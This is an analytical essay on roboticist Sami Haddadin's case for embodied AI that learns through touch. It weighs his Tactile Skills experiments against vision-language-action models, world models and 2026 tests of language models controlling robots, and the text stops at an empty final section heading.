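# Sami Haddadin on embodied AI and purely digital AI

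## Sami Haddadin and his case for AI that learns through a body

Sami Haddadin is a German electrical engineer and computer scientist who builds robots that work by touch. In talks and interviews, mostly from 2024 and 2025, he argues that AI for the physical world has to learn by acting in it through a body, and that the statistics of recorded data are not enough. Some roboticists expect a robot's competence to come mainly from its own contact with things, while others expect it to come mainly from large models that have already learned from text, images and video.

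Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body and learns from the results; people in industry often call it "physical AI". Purely digital AI has no body and takes in and produces only data, such as text, images or code. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Jürgen Beyerer, who heads a Fraunhofer research institute, uses "embodied AI" more broadly. In an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI specialists, he applies the term to any robot with AI in it and contrasts it with "virtual" systems that exist only in computers. He does not require the robot to learn from what it does, but Haddadin does, and much of Haddadin's argument depends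 on that requirement.

### A career in robots that touch

Haddadin came to learning machines through research on robot collisions. He worked at the German Aerospace Center from 2005 to 2013, according to *Professor Dr Sami Haddadin*, his profile at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, by Haddadin and Knobbe, describes his 2011 doctoral thesis, in which he analysed the injuries that robots can cause and worked out how a robot should handle a collision. He became a professor in Hanover in 2014 and founded the company Franka Emika in Munich in 2016. A year later the company introduced its robot arm, the Panda, which controls the force it applies and yields to a push. A user can teach it a task by guiding it through the motion by hand.

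In 2018 he moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he became founding director of the centre now known as the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence. In October 2024 he joined the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi as vice president for research and professor of robotics. He is still a professor there but may no longer be vice president. He was vice president in October 2025, when he signed a research agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News' *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*, and Nature Conferences gave him the same title as a keynote speaker for a meeting in October 2026. But in mid-2026 MBZUAI's own pages, *Sami Haddadin* and the staff list in *Robotics Research Department*, gave his title only as "Professor of Robotics". The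 university's pages are the better guide because speaker biographies easily go out of date.

Haddadin has a stake in the field he recommends. An earlier company of his, Kastanienbaum, was a spin-off from the German Aerospace Center, as Helmholtz's *My colleague, the machine* notes, and Falling Walls' *Portrait of Sami Haddadin* credits his work with leading to commercial robots from Franka Emika, KUKA, Skydio and Reactive Robotics. If robots must learn by touch, they need the kind of hardware he has spent his career designing. Most of his statements have also reached the public through universities announcing his lectures or papers. This is a reason to read his exact words closely, though it doesn't make him wrong.

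### How the argument developed

Achim Lilienthal and Haddadin published an early version of this argument in German in Physik Journal (2020). They described a robot that has to find the source of a gas. The robot cannot determine from a physical model alone when it has arrived, because it disturbs the gas and never observes the whole cloud. Machine learning could in principle find the answer from many examples, but they wrote that it has difficulty when training conditions do not sufficiently resemble those in use. They proposed combining physical knowledge with learning from data. They did not say that the robot had to gather its own data, but they already wrote of a "next phase" of AI, which they wanted Germany to help shape.

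In October 2024, Haddadin told the Aletihad Forum, a newspaper's conference in Abu Dhabi, that "the next phase of AI is the ones with the bodies" (Al Khawaldeh, 2024, *MBZUAI researcher outlines AI’s leap from digital to physical realm*). He pointed to SpaceX, which had just caught a returning rocket with two giant mechanical arms, and to medicine, where a doctor in Munich could examine a patient in Abu Dhabi through a robot. Both examples show computers acting in the physical world, but neither involves a machine that learns by touch.

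Haddadin made the claim about learning in *AI That Moves, Adapts, and Learns*, an interview that Columbia University published in February 2025 ahead of his keynote at its AI summit. He said that embodied AI "learns through experience and interaction, much like humans", and that it builds its models of the world from sensory feedback "rather than just analyzing statistical data". The word "just" implies that statistical data is useful but not enough. The article also draws a blunter contrast, saying that LLMs exist entirely in a digital realm, but that is Columbia's wording, not his. His own claim is also partly a definition. If he calls a system embodied AI only when it learns by interaction, the claim is true by definition. Evidence is still needed that robots that learn this way do better than robots that start with a finished model. In the interview, he gives reasons to expect this but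 no results.

His main reason is that the physical world is never fully explored and keeps changing, so "there will never be a fixed 'solution' to embodied AI", as he told Columbia. He compared a robot in a hospital or a home to a self-driving car, which has to deal with pedestrians, weather and construction detours. The robot's own body changes too. In the abstract of an earlier talk, MBZUAI's *Tactile robots*, he described machines that "learn their self" and so adapt when their build or dynamics change. As one step in that direction, Haddadin and Knobbe mention a neural network from 2018 with basic laws of mechanics built in, which learned the body structure and dynamics of a humanoid robot.

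The comparison with the car shows a weakness in the argument. A car can brake for a pedestrian it has never seen without learning anything at that moment, provided its earlier training was broad enough. Every robot in a changing world has to cope with surprises, but it has to learn on the job only when its earlier training is insufficient, as when a gripper wears down or an unfamiliar connector jams. How often that happens is an empirical question that cannot be settled by observing that the world is unpredictable.

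In the same interview, Haddadin compared a child with a robot. A child picks up a toy from the floor without thinking, while a robot has to perceive the toy, plan a movement and adjust to the toy's shape and weight. Yet computers beat world champions at chess. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who observed in 1988 that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests fairly easily but can hardly acquire the skills of a one-year-old. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* illustrates it with a chess game in which the computer finds the winning move in a fraction of a second, but the robot knocks down a row of pawns while grabbing for a knight. Chalvatzaki (2025), a roboticist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, still cited the paradox in October 2025 as the reason embodied intelligence is so hard.

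Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, because natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only recently. This explanation supports Haddadin's case less than the paradox itself does. If a child's grasp is partly inherited, then a learner can start with some physical skill already built in, and perhaps a robot can too. The paradox shows that physical skill is hard for machines, but not that they can gain it only through practice with a body.

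Haddadin came closest to filling that gap in July 2025. MBZUAI's *Tools of the trade* (2025), an article about Tactile Skills, his group's method for teaching robots manual tasks, quotes him as saying: "Many physical skills cannot be learned through observation alone." He added that watching someone play the guitar does not teach you to play it: "You have to do it to understand it." The example works because a spectator cannot feel how hard to press the strings or what happens when the pressure is wrong. Similarly, a video of a mechanic tightening a bolt shows the spanner turning but not the force applied.

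Guitarists also learn from teachers and sheet music, though, and Haddadin's robots have an equivalent. He said in the same article that his group had drawn on centuries of vocational training, especially the standardised curricula of German industry. The robot starts from what tradespeople have written down and learns the rest by practice. So the word "alone" in his sentence matters as much as "just" did in the Columbia interview.

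The guitar argument is also ambiguous in a way that matters to the dispute with people who favour large digital models. Haddadin may mean that touch carries information no recording could pass on, or that nobody has yet recorded enough of it. MBZUAI's article opens with the shortage of recordings, stating in the university's own words that language models had decades of internet data to learn from, while robots have no comparable store of human motor skills. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), with Haddadin as last author, made a similar point in *A Scalable Platform for Robot Learning and Physical Skill Data Collection*. They wrote that a scarcity of data, especially on robots that control force as they handle things, was holding back foundation models. According to the project's web page, the group set up 50 two-armed robots, built from Panda arms, in a basement of the Deutsches Museum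 in Munich in 2023.

If the only problem is that data from physical contact is scarce, some robots have to collect it, but not every robot does. Haddadin's idea of "collective learning" suggests the same. In the abstract of a 2021 talk at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he wrote that a skill one robot learns will be instantly available to all the others in its network. A robot that receives a skill this way learns from recorded data that originally came from a body, without practising the skill itself.

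### How far the claim reaches

Haddadin has said that many physical skills need physical practice and, more strongly, that embodied AI is the next stage of AI. These claims are easy to confuse with each other and with a still stronger one, that general intelligence of any kind needs a body. It is unclear whether he believes the third claim.

The title of his Columbia keynote on 4 March 2025, given in Columbia News' *Columbia Holds Campus-Wide Summit on Artificial Intelligence* as "Robots and the Search for Universal Intelligence", can be read as the strongest version of his case. His abstract for a talk of the same title in Berlin, which the hosts later cancelled, is more specific. In Fritz Haber Institute's *Robots and the Search for Universal Intelligence*, he describes the goal as "Universal Physical and Embodied Intelligence", a robot brain that can sense and respond to the physical world,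 interact safely and learn from experience. "Universal" there seems to mean one brain for many bodies and many tasks. That fits what he told Columbia the keynote was about, how to build AI systems that "can connect to different embodiments". An intelligence that can connect to different bodies is to some degree separable from each of them, which is in some tension with the idea that a mind grows out of one particular body. His phrase for the goal may also be a programme's name as much as a thesis, since Yoshihiko Nakamura, who chairs the robotics department at MBZUAI, uses it in Zawya's *MBZUAI hosts inaugural AI and robotics conference focused on healthcare* for a platform that the university is building.

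Other descriptions of his view emphasize the body more. Leopoldina says he argues that true progress requires the "co-design of embodiment and intelligence". TUM's announcement of his May 2024 plenary lecture at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, *Sami Haddadin to Deliver Plenary Talk at ICRA 2024 Conference*, gives the theme as the autonomous co-evolution of the two. Both are institutions' summaries, and both can also be read as engineering advice to develop a robot arm and its software together, which would imply nothing about a system without an arm.

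*A call for embodied AI* (2024) proposes embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and contrasts it with LLMs. The paper argues that embodied AI is the best route, which goes further than Haddadin's own published words, but it does not prove that other routes would fail.

### Language models and "dogmatism"

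Haddadin also sees a use for LLMs. At the Aletihad Forum he described MBZUAI as investing across the whole range, from digital language models to physical robotics. In Al Khawaldeh's paraphrase, he expected the combination to be the most useful and to bring the most economic benefit. As the university's vice president for research, he could be expected to endorse its investments, so this is weak evidence by itself. His German chapter *Künstliche Intelligenz mit Körper* ("AI with a body") is better evidence. In it, Haddadin (2024) holds that AI with a body and AI without one work in fundamentally different ways, and adds in the same sentence that the great advances in AI without a body now benefit AI with one. The chapter introduces his Munich institute as new, so he probably wrote it some years before its 2024 copyright date, and well before he had a post in Abu Dhabi.

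After the Columbia keynote, the engineering dean, Shih-Fu Chang, asked Haddadin what students should learn. He replied that overcoming the limits of current AI is very hard and takes a lot of mathematics and engineering, as well as bridges to data science. He then added, as quoted in Columbia Engineering's *What Embodied AI Means for Discovery and Humanity*, "I see a lot of dogmatism in AI research." He didn't say whom he meant. The complaint could apply to people who expect ever larger models to take care of everything, or to roboticists who distrust learning from data. It probably covers both, since he went straight on to call for integrating the fields. He and Lilienthal had taken much the same position in 2020.

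In the Berlin abstract, Haddadin identifies "a true robot brain", rather than a body, as the main thing robots lack. He told Columbia that household robots still faced problems of safety, cost and adaptability, and he told MBZUAI in July 2025 that in most practical settings a robot's performance was "nowhere near that of a skilled human". He added that he saw robots as assistants, and that replacing a worker would also mean building the infrastructure to support the robot, including power, maintenance and training.

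### Robots that do experiments

Haddadin's largest hope for embodied AI is in scientific research. He told Columbia the hypothesis is that if researchers make progress on machines that can solve physical problems in different bodies, they can take steps towards automating science. He compared embodied AI to the telescope and the microscope, which extended what people could observe, and imagined robots that design and test hypotheses together with scientists. Leopoldina's profile lists more modest beginnings: laboratory robots that help with molecule synthesis, drug discovery and cell analysis.

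The hope follows from the rest of his argument. A purely digital system can propose an experiment, but something with hands has to mix the reagents and handle the samples. The machine then uses the result to correct its next attempt, much as a guitarist does after a wrong note. The hope therefore concerns experimental science, since mathematics requires no physical handling. The Berlin abstract accordingly refers to discovery "in the Natural Sciences".

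Haddadin told Chang that people would keep the leading role. They would ask the questions, set the boundaries and use their knowledge of the subject to tune the AI to its task. The AI would answer the questions faster and more accurately, and scientists would spend less time at the bench. A month earlier, he had called embodied AI "a curious discoverer in its own right". A robot that designs its own hypotheses already chooses some of the questions, so the two descriptions are consistent only if people choose the goal and the robot chooses the smaller questions on the way to it.

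## What his experiments on robot touch show

Haddadin's group published the fullest technical test of his view so far, Tactile Skills, in Nature Machine Intelligence in June 2025. In *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy*, Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues (2025) set out to give a robot arm the manual skills that apprentices learn in industry, such as plugging in a connector, turning a key or cutting cloth. Lead author Lars Johannsmeier was Haddadin's doctoral student, and Haddadin is the last author. The robots succeeded nearly every time. Only part of their skill came from practice, though, which matters in judging whether the result supports the idea that a machine has to learn through its body.

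### How a tactile skill works

A tactile skill combines a policy, a controller, a robot that can measure contact, and a learning algorithm. The policy simultaneously commands a desired motion and a desired wrench, which is force and torque together. To cut cloth, for example, it commands the knife to move along a line while pushing down with constant force.

The controller turns both commands into torques for the motors. It builds on impedance control, which makes a robot yield to contact like a spring with a damper, and adds the commanded wrench. In slightly simplified notation, the control law is:

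τ = Jᵀ (f − K e − D ė)

Here τ stands for the torques at the robot's joints and f for the desired wrench at its hand. The motion error e is the hand's actual position and orientation minus the commanded ones, and ė is how fast that error is changing. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and D the damping. J, the Jacobian, describes how the hand moves when each joint turns, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the hand into torques at the joints.

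*A Framework for Robot Manipulation* (Johannsmeier, Gerchow and Haddadin, 2018) sets an upper stiffness limit of 2,000 newtons per metre for the same type of arm. At that stiffness, if the hand is 5 millimetres off target, the spring term produces a force of 10 newtons back toward the target, roughly the weight of a litre of water. At a tenth of that stiffness, the force is 1 newton and the hand mostly gives way. A slightly misaligned plug may slide into place at one setting and jam at the other. The term f lets the robot press with a chosen force even when its hand is exactly on target.

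The 2025 experiments used a robot arm from Franka Emika, a company in which Haddadin declared a minority shareholding. The arm has seven joints with torque sensors and accepts new torque commands 1,000 times a second.

After each attempt, the learning algorithm scores the result and proposes new values for parameters such as speed, stiffness and pushing force. It begins with values spread evenly over the permitted range. Once it has enough successes and failures, it trains a classifier to identify promising settings and mostly tries those. Each optimisation took 200 attempts and ran on a small computer without a graphics processor. The algorithm changes only the parameter values and leaves the policy itself, including its sequence of steps, as the experts designed it.

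### Plugging in an Ethernet cable

The group uses inserting an Ethernet plug as an example. An expert first writes a formal description of the task. The gripper must hold the plug firmly before the robot starts, and the attempt fails if the grip weakens. The plug has to reach a point near the socket and then touch the socket. The robot registers contact when the force passes a threshold. The attempt succeeds when the plug is within a set distance of its final position.

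The group then looks for a suitable policy in its taxonomy of manual tasks. Eleven policies can produce the complex forces needed to search for the hole. Five of these can also reach the required end state, and three of those are certain to go through the steps in the description. The group chooses the one with the fewest parameters, because it leaves the least to learn. People did this selection by hand, although Johannsmeier and colleagues wrote that software could take it over.

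A person first shows the robot the goal position by guiding its arm there. The chosen policy then moves the plug to the starting point and drives it forward until it makes contact. Next, it pushes the plug with a constant force while moving it in a small looping pattern, which helps overcome friction. After tuning, the robot inserted the plug in 1.04 seconds on average and succeeded in every test run.

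### What the robots achieved

Johannsmeier and colleagues tested 28 skills and ran each skill model 50 times. Where appropriate, they shifted the goal position at random to imitate factory disturbances. They optimised for short execution time and for low contact torque in separate experiments, and most success rates were at or close to 100% in both.

The lowest success rate was 66%, for swiping on a tablet with low contact torque as the goal. The same swipe never failed in the execution-time results. The failures likely occurred because a touchscreen does not register a touch that is too light. Moving a lever gently succeeded 86% of the time, and inserting a cylinder succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs.

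The 28 skills cover only 14 kinds of action. Cutting cardboard, cloth and foil, for example, counts as three skills. The group used one policy for each kind of action and changed only the parameters from object to object. This reuse is one of the better arguments for the method, since a new object does not need a new program.

In a longer test, the robot assembled a bottle-gripping mechanism for a filling plant. The job took eight steps, including inserting and screwing, with some clearances under a tenth of a millimetre. The robot finished in 100 seconds and succeeded in all 50 runs. That result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, so a factory would need a much longer trial. MBZUAI reported in July 2025 that companies in Europe and China were already piloting the framework, and that the developers still planned to evaluate its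 long-term reliability.

The conditions were also favourable. The gripper held every object by locking its shape between the fingers, and the method cannot yet cope with an object that slips or shifts in the grip. The group also left out soft materials, which seems to mean tasks where the robot has to control how an object deforms, since it did cut cloth and bend cables. MBZUAI's *New Physical AI-Framework Enables Rapid Learning of Complex Skills in Robotics* (2025) advertised near-perfect success even under unexpected changes in "object positioning or environmental conditions". The experiments support the part about positioning, within limits the group chose, but they don't show what happens when a plug twists between the robot's fingers, which would be common in a home.

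### How much came from practice

Before the robot's first attempt, experts had described the task, designed the policies, chosen among them and set the range for each parameter. An expert also tuned some of the final parameter values by hand, so the robot did not learn all of them itself. The success rates therefore measure the combination of expert knowledge, force control and practice.

*Multi-Level Structure vs. End-to-End-Learning in High-Performance Tactile Robotic Manipulation* (Voigt, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2020) introduced the learning algorithm that the 2025 study used. In the 2020 experiment, a robot learned to put a key in a lock, a skill with 23 adjustable parameters. In the first 20 attempts, when the algorithm was only sampling settings evenly, about 51% succeeded; by the last 20 of 200 attempts, almost 99% did. So the experts' design was good enough for about half of the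 untrained settings to work, and practice made the skill reliable.

Practice mattered more on a harder task. In the 2018 study, a robot had to push an aluminium peg into a hole with a clearance far below a tenth of a millimetre. Random sampling produced some usable settings, but the results varied too much to rely on. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best attempts, found better settings, and more consistently. On this and two easier tasks, the algorithm found a working solution in 2 to 4 minutes and a well-tuned one in 5 to 20.

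It is less clear that the robot has to do the learning itself. Johannsmeier's doctoral thesis, *Towards Autonomous Policy Synthesis* (2023), compared automatic learning with tuning by an expert programmer. The task was to pick up a key, turn it in a lock, put it back and press a button. The learning algorithm needed about 80 minutes for all the skills involved, and the programmer about 12. The robot then took 10.3 seconds with the learned settings and 10.4 with the expert's. The programmer also worked by trying settings on the real arm, so both methods depended on physical trials, but the programmer learned from them about as well as the algorithm did, and faster.

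Five people did the same task in 5.5 seconds at a normal pace. They could see, while the robot had no camera but had received the exact position of every object. The robot inserted the key in 0.70 seconds, slightly faster than the 0.82 seconds people took at full speed. It lost most of its time on simpler steps, such as grabbing the key, which took it 3.08 seconds compared with 0.62 for people at full speed. Johannsmeier attributed the gap to awkward transitions between skills and poor coordination of touch when grasping and placing.

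The thesis is also relevant to Haddadin's idea of collective learning. Five robots worked through nine insertion tasks, six with cylinders and three with keys, in about 117,000 attempts. The robots usually learned to insert a cylinder much faster when they started from the settings for another cylinder, and settings for keys mostly helped with other keys. Settings transferred between cylinders and keys helped only a little and sometimes slowed learning. The experiment moved knowledge between tasks rather than between robots, but it suggests that a robot receiving a shared skill would often still have to practise with a different object.

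None of these experiments included a robot that learned only by watching, for example from video, so they do not test Haddadin's guitar argument. They show that practice improves a well-designed skill, but not that observation alone could never be enough.

### Comparisons with other methods

The main rival approach is the vision-language-action model, a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In the 2025 paper, Johannsmeier and colleagues wrote that tailored policies generally outperform "more complex and initially unspecific ones", such as vision-language-action models, when the task is narrow and strictly specified. They based this claim on what they had "empirically found" in the 2018 and 2020 studies.

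Neither study tested a vision-language-action model. The 2025 paper cites two such models, both from 2024. The 2018 experiments compared four ways of searching for parameters within the group's own framework, so they did not include a rival kind of policy.

The 2020 study tested four rival methods of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. All four failed to insert the key, but they started from scratch and had to set the torque of each joint directly, with a new command only every tenth of a second. They also had only 200 attempts, and Voigt and colleagues limited their conclusion to that number. According to a survey in the 2018 paper, some earlier neural-network systems had needed 500 to 800 attempts for easier versions of the task.

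Johannsmeier's thesis later tested one of the four methods, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in an easier setup. The network commanded forces at the hand instead of joint torques and had 500 attempts to learn to insert a cylinder. It sometimes reached success rates above 90% within the first 100 attempts, but later got stuck below 2%. This is good evidence that learning from scratch was unreliable on these tasks, but we can infer little from it about a model already trained on large amounts of robot data. The claim that a tailored policy beats such a model at a narrow task is plausible, but testing it requires a direct comparison.

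In the paper's energy comparison, Johannsmeier and colleagues also compared their framework, GGTWreP, only with DDPG, which they called an example of the state of the art although it dated from 2015. They reported that GGTWreP needed "an order of magnitude less energy", or about a tenth as much. The comparison covers the energy that the computers used for learning but leaves out the electricity that moves the arm.

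Three weeks after publication, MBZUAI described the method as "up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient" than common reinforcement learning methods. The university gave no source, and the number does not appear in the paper's main text. The paper's chart uses a logarithmic scale and runs to about 800 skills, so the figure may come from the far end of a curve. The group had built only 28 skills, so that end is presumably a projection. The tenfold figure is safer to use, but it is a comparison with DDPG, not with deep learning in general.

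### A robot that works out its own shape

Engineers must know the arm's geometry to calculate the Jacobian used in the control law for tactile skills. Haddadin would like robots to discover this geometry themselves, as part of what he called their "topological, kinematic, and dynamic self" in the abstract for his 2022 MBZUAI talk.

In *Machine learning-driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin (2023) dealt with a robot's topology (which parts connect to which) and kinematics (where the joints sit). They gave a program readings from the robot's internal sensors, such as joint positions and the rotation of each body part, without telling it how these belonged together. For each pair of signals, the program calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other. Parts on either side of a joint move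 in related ways, so the pattern of strong links shows how the body fits together. The program then used basic laws of motion to find each joint's position and orientation.

The method recovered the correct structure of an arm, a six-legged robot and a humanoid. Only the arm was also a physical machine; the signals for the other two came from a simulator, according to the study's data release, *Data from: Machine learning driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology* (2023). In *How robots learn to recognize themselves*, from Haddadin's Munich institute, MIRMI, the researchers suggested a practical use, in which a robot could treat a tool as a temporary extension of its body. The study is a purer case of learning through a body than the Ethernet plug experiment, because the program relies almost entirely on movement signals. But those signals can come from a simulated body, at least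 for learning its shape.

### Plans to use language models

Although it emphasizes touch, the Tactile Skills group wants help from purely digital AI. Its method still needs people to design policies for new kinds of action, and it has much left to cover. Johannsmeier and colleagues counted more than 130 state-certified technical apprenticeships in Germany and about 34,000 German industrial standards. They proposed that LLMs could at least partly translate this material into formal robot skills, and cited research suggesting that LLMs could also write the policies.

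They also plan to let users describe a task in ordinary language. An LLM or a model that handles both images and text would turn the request into a formal description, and the framework would select a policy and tune it on the robot. Much of what experts now supply would then come from a model without a body, while the robot would still have to find the right speed, stiffness and force by trying. The method needs little data to train each skill, but the group warned that building specialised models to automate the experts' part would take very large amounts of data and a broad community effort.

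## The case for building robot intelligence from digital models

Supporters of the rival approach expect large digital models to supply much more of a robot's skill than the Tactile Skills group does. They point out that most of what a robot has to get right in a kitchen takes knowledge rather than control of force. It has to recognise a mug, put it upside down in the rack and notice when the rack is full. Text, pictures and video already contain this knowledge. Recordings of other robots add how arms and grippers move, and a few demonstrations cover whatever is peculiar to a new body, so they see physical practice as a short last step.

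A robot built on a general digital model still senses and acts through a body, so the dispute is about where its competence comes from. Building on such a model also has an economic advantage. The model improves whenever its developer trains a new version, even one not intended for robots, while a library of tailored skills grows only as fast as experts can design them.

### From camera image to movement

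The main tool of this approach is the vision-language-action model. In a typical design, the model cuts each camera image into small patches, then turns each patch and each word of the instruction into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, computes how these pieces relate to one another, and a final stage outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

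Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text. People then steer robots by remote control through many tasks, and the model learns to reproduce what they did. In its simplest form, training adjusts the model to make this error small across all the recordings:

‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²

Here o is what the cameras show, ℓ the instruction, a the movement the operator made, and π(o, ℓ) the movement the model outputs. The simple form has a known flaw. If half the operators steered left around a cup and half steered right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the cup. Many current models therefore learn the whole range of good movements and pick one.

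The formula doesn't include a term for success. A tactile skill improves because an algorithm scores each of the robot's own attempts, while a purely imitative model learns from attempts that someone else steered. Developers can add a later stage where the robot learns from its own results, but imitation doesn't require it.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, plans the steps and checks progress, while the vision-language-action model moves the robot. The company also has a smaller version that runs on the robot. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that this version adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, even if the new robot has a very different shape and different sensors. This is good evidence that practice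 can come late and be brief, although she gives no success rates for the adapted robots. Each tactile skill also took 200 attempts, but those attempts taught only one skill to one robot.

### Rehearsing in a world model

Some tasks are too slow or dangerous for a robot to practise physically. A robot can practise inserting keys thousands of times without harming anyone, but it couldn't safely learn to lift a patient that way.

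One substitute is a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. In symbols, s′ ≈ f(s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A robot can plan by running many possible sequences of actions through the model and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Developers can also train a policy inside the model, so that the early failures happen only in software.

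Prediction errors accumulate, however. If each predicted step had an independent 99% chance of staying close enough to reality, only about 37% of 100-step predictions would be usable. Planning a long task therefore needs either a very accurate model or frequent checks against the real scene.

Haddadin's own university, MBZUAI, is building a world model called PAN. The university's *Beyond language* (2026) describes PAN as an interactive, general model that can simulate over long horizons. In an interview reported there, MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, stresses physical experience, like Haddadin. "People cannot learn how to swim by reading a book," he says, because they have to get into the water and feel it. But while Haddadin wants the robot to practise, Xing wants to train a model on images, sound, touch and other sensor readings as well as text, so that it can simulate how the physical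 world evolves.

The two also differ on science. Haddadin hopes for robots that carry out experiments. Xing, co-founder and chief scientist of GenBio AI, wants to simulate a diseased cell and test drugs on it in software, which he concedes is "still quite far" off. The difference is smaller than it looks, because robots like those Haddadin's group set up in Munich could collect touch data for world models that need it.

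### A car plant and a simulated humanoid

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its newest vision-language-action model, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable so far in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and, with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins on these lines and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A reasoning model managed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

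The robot had a few weeks of further training on top of its general knowledge, and Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited that training with a marked improvement, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. A few weeks is still short for a factory job, so this fits the rival view fairly well. Google did not disclose how many trials the 96% success rate was based on, how long they took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. The project is a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 would be a lot on a car line. Parada's account of the previous version mentions vision and language as inputs but not touch.

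The new model also improved on tasks that need more contact. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists its success rates against an earlier baseline. The rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 5% to 100% for picking up a pastry with tongs, from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 0% to 40% for folding trousers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested a purer form of the rival view in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The company had general language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and task details.

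OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. The models did much worse at household work. In 90 attempts across all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

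Five practice episodes are very few, which supports the rival case, but what the models wrote down still came from acting through a simulated body. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a popular demonstration in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. In both cases a digital model learned from the results of its actions, which is close to what Haddadin asks of embodied AI, though it needed very little practice.

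Other tests used real robots. The robotics company XDOF had Astra operate two-armed machines on 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in that test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts general language models in the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. These results illustrate the economic argument, since each new general model brought a large gain in robot control.

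Models without a body have done far more impressive things in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof is evidence against the claim that any kind of general intelligence needs a body, though Haddadin may not hold that view. It has no bearing on his claim that many physical skills need physical practice, and little bearing on whether embodied AI is the next stage of the field. If anything, it makes Moravec's paradox more striking, because the best language models still could not load a washing machine a month later.

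### Keys and peanut butter without touch

Some of the evidence that fits Haddadin's position least well comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains robots by demonstration. The man who devised a set of challenges for humanoid robots recalls in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. He then visited the company and learned that its robots did both using only vision. "Apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works," he says.

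A robot can press on something without measuring force. Under the spring-like control that Haddadin's group uses, a hand that stops short of its commanded position keeps pushing towards it. So a policy that aims slightly past the surface of the bread will push the knife down, and the camera shows whether the peanut butter is spreading. Any robot that gives a little under load works roughly this way. Enough demonstrations can teach the policy where to aim.

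Johannsmeier's robot inserted its key without a camera, using touch and known positions, so neither sight nor touch is strictly necessary for the task. Touch may make insertion more reliable when the camera cannot see the contact. A plug resting on the rim of a socket can look like one that has started to go in, especially with a hand in the way, but the forces are different.

Results for Google's July model are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a five-fingered hand screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time and was better at unscrewing one. Screwing in a bulb requires keeping it aligned while applying torque, and feeling the thread should help with that. But it also requires more accurate movement, which could explain the difference instead. 量子位 likewise observes that robot models tend to do well at simple grasping and placing,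 and markedly worse with complex contact, tools and soft objects. Soft objects, though, are hard to see properly as well as hard to feel.

To measure how much touch itself helps, researchers would have to train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations with the same robot, and give force readings to only one. None of these results comes from such a test. They show that touch is not always needed, but not how many failures it would prevent.

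Haddadin said that many physical skills cannot be learned "through observation alone", and he could reply that Physical Intelligence's robots do more than observe. Someone operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the recordings contain the robot's own movements, which a video of a person would not. This reply supports the need for a body somewhere in the training, but not the need for touch or for each robot to practise by itself.

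### From simulated practice to real contact

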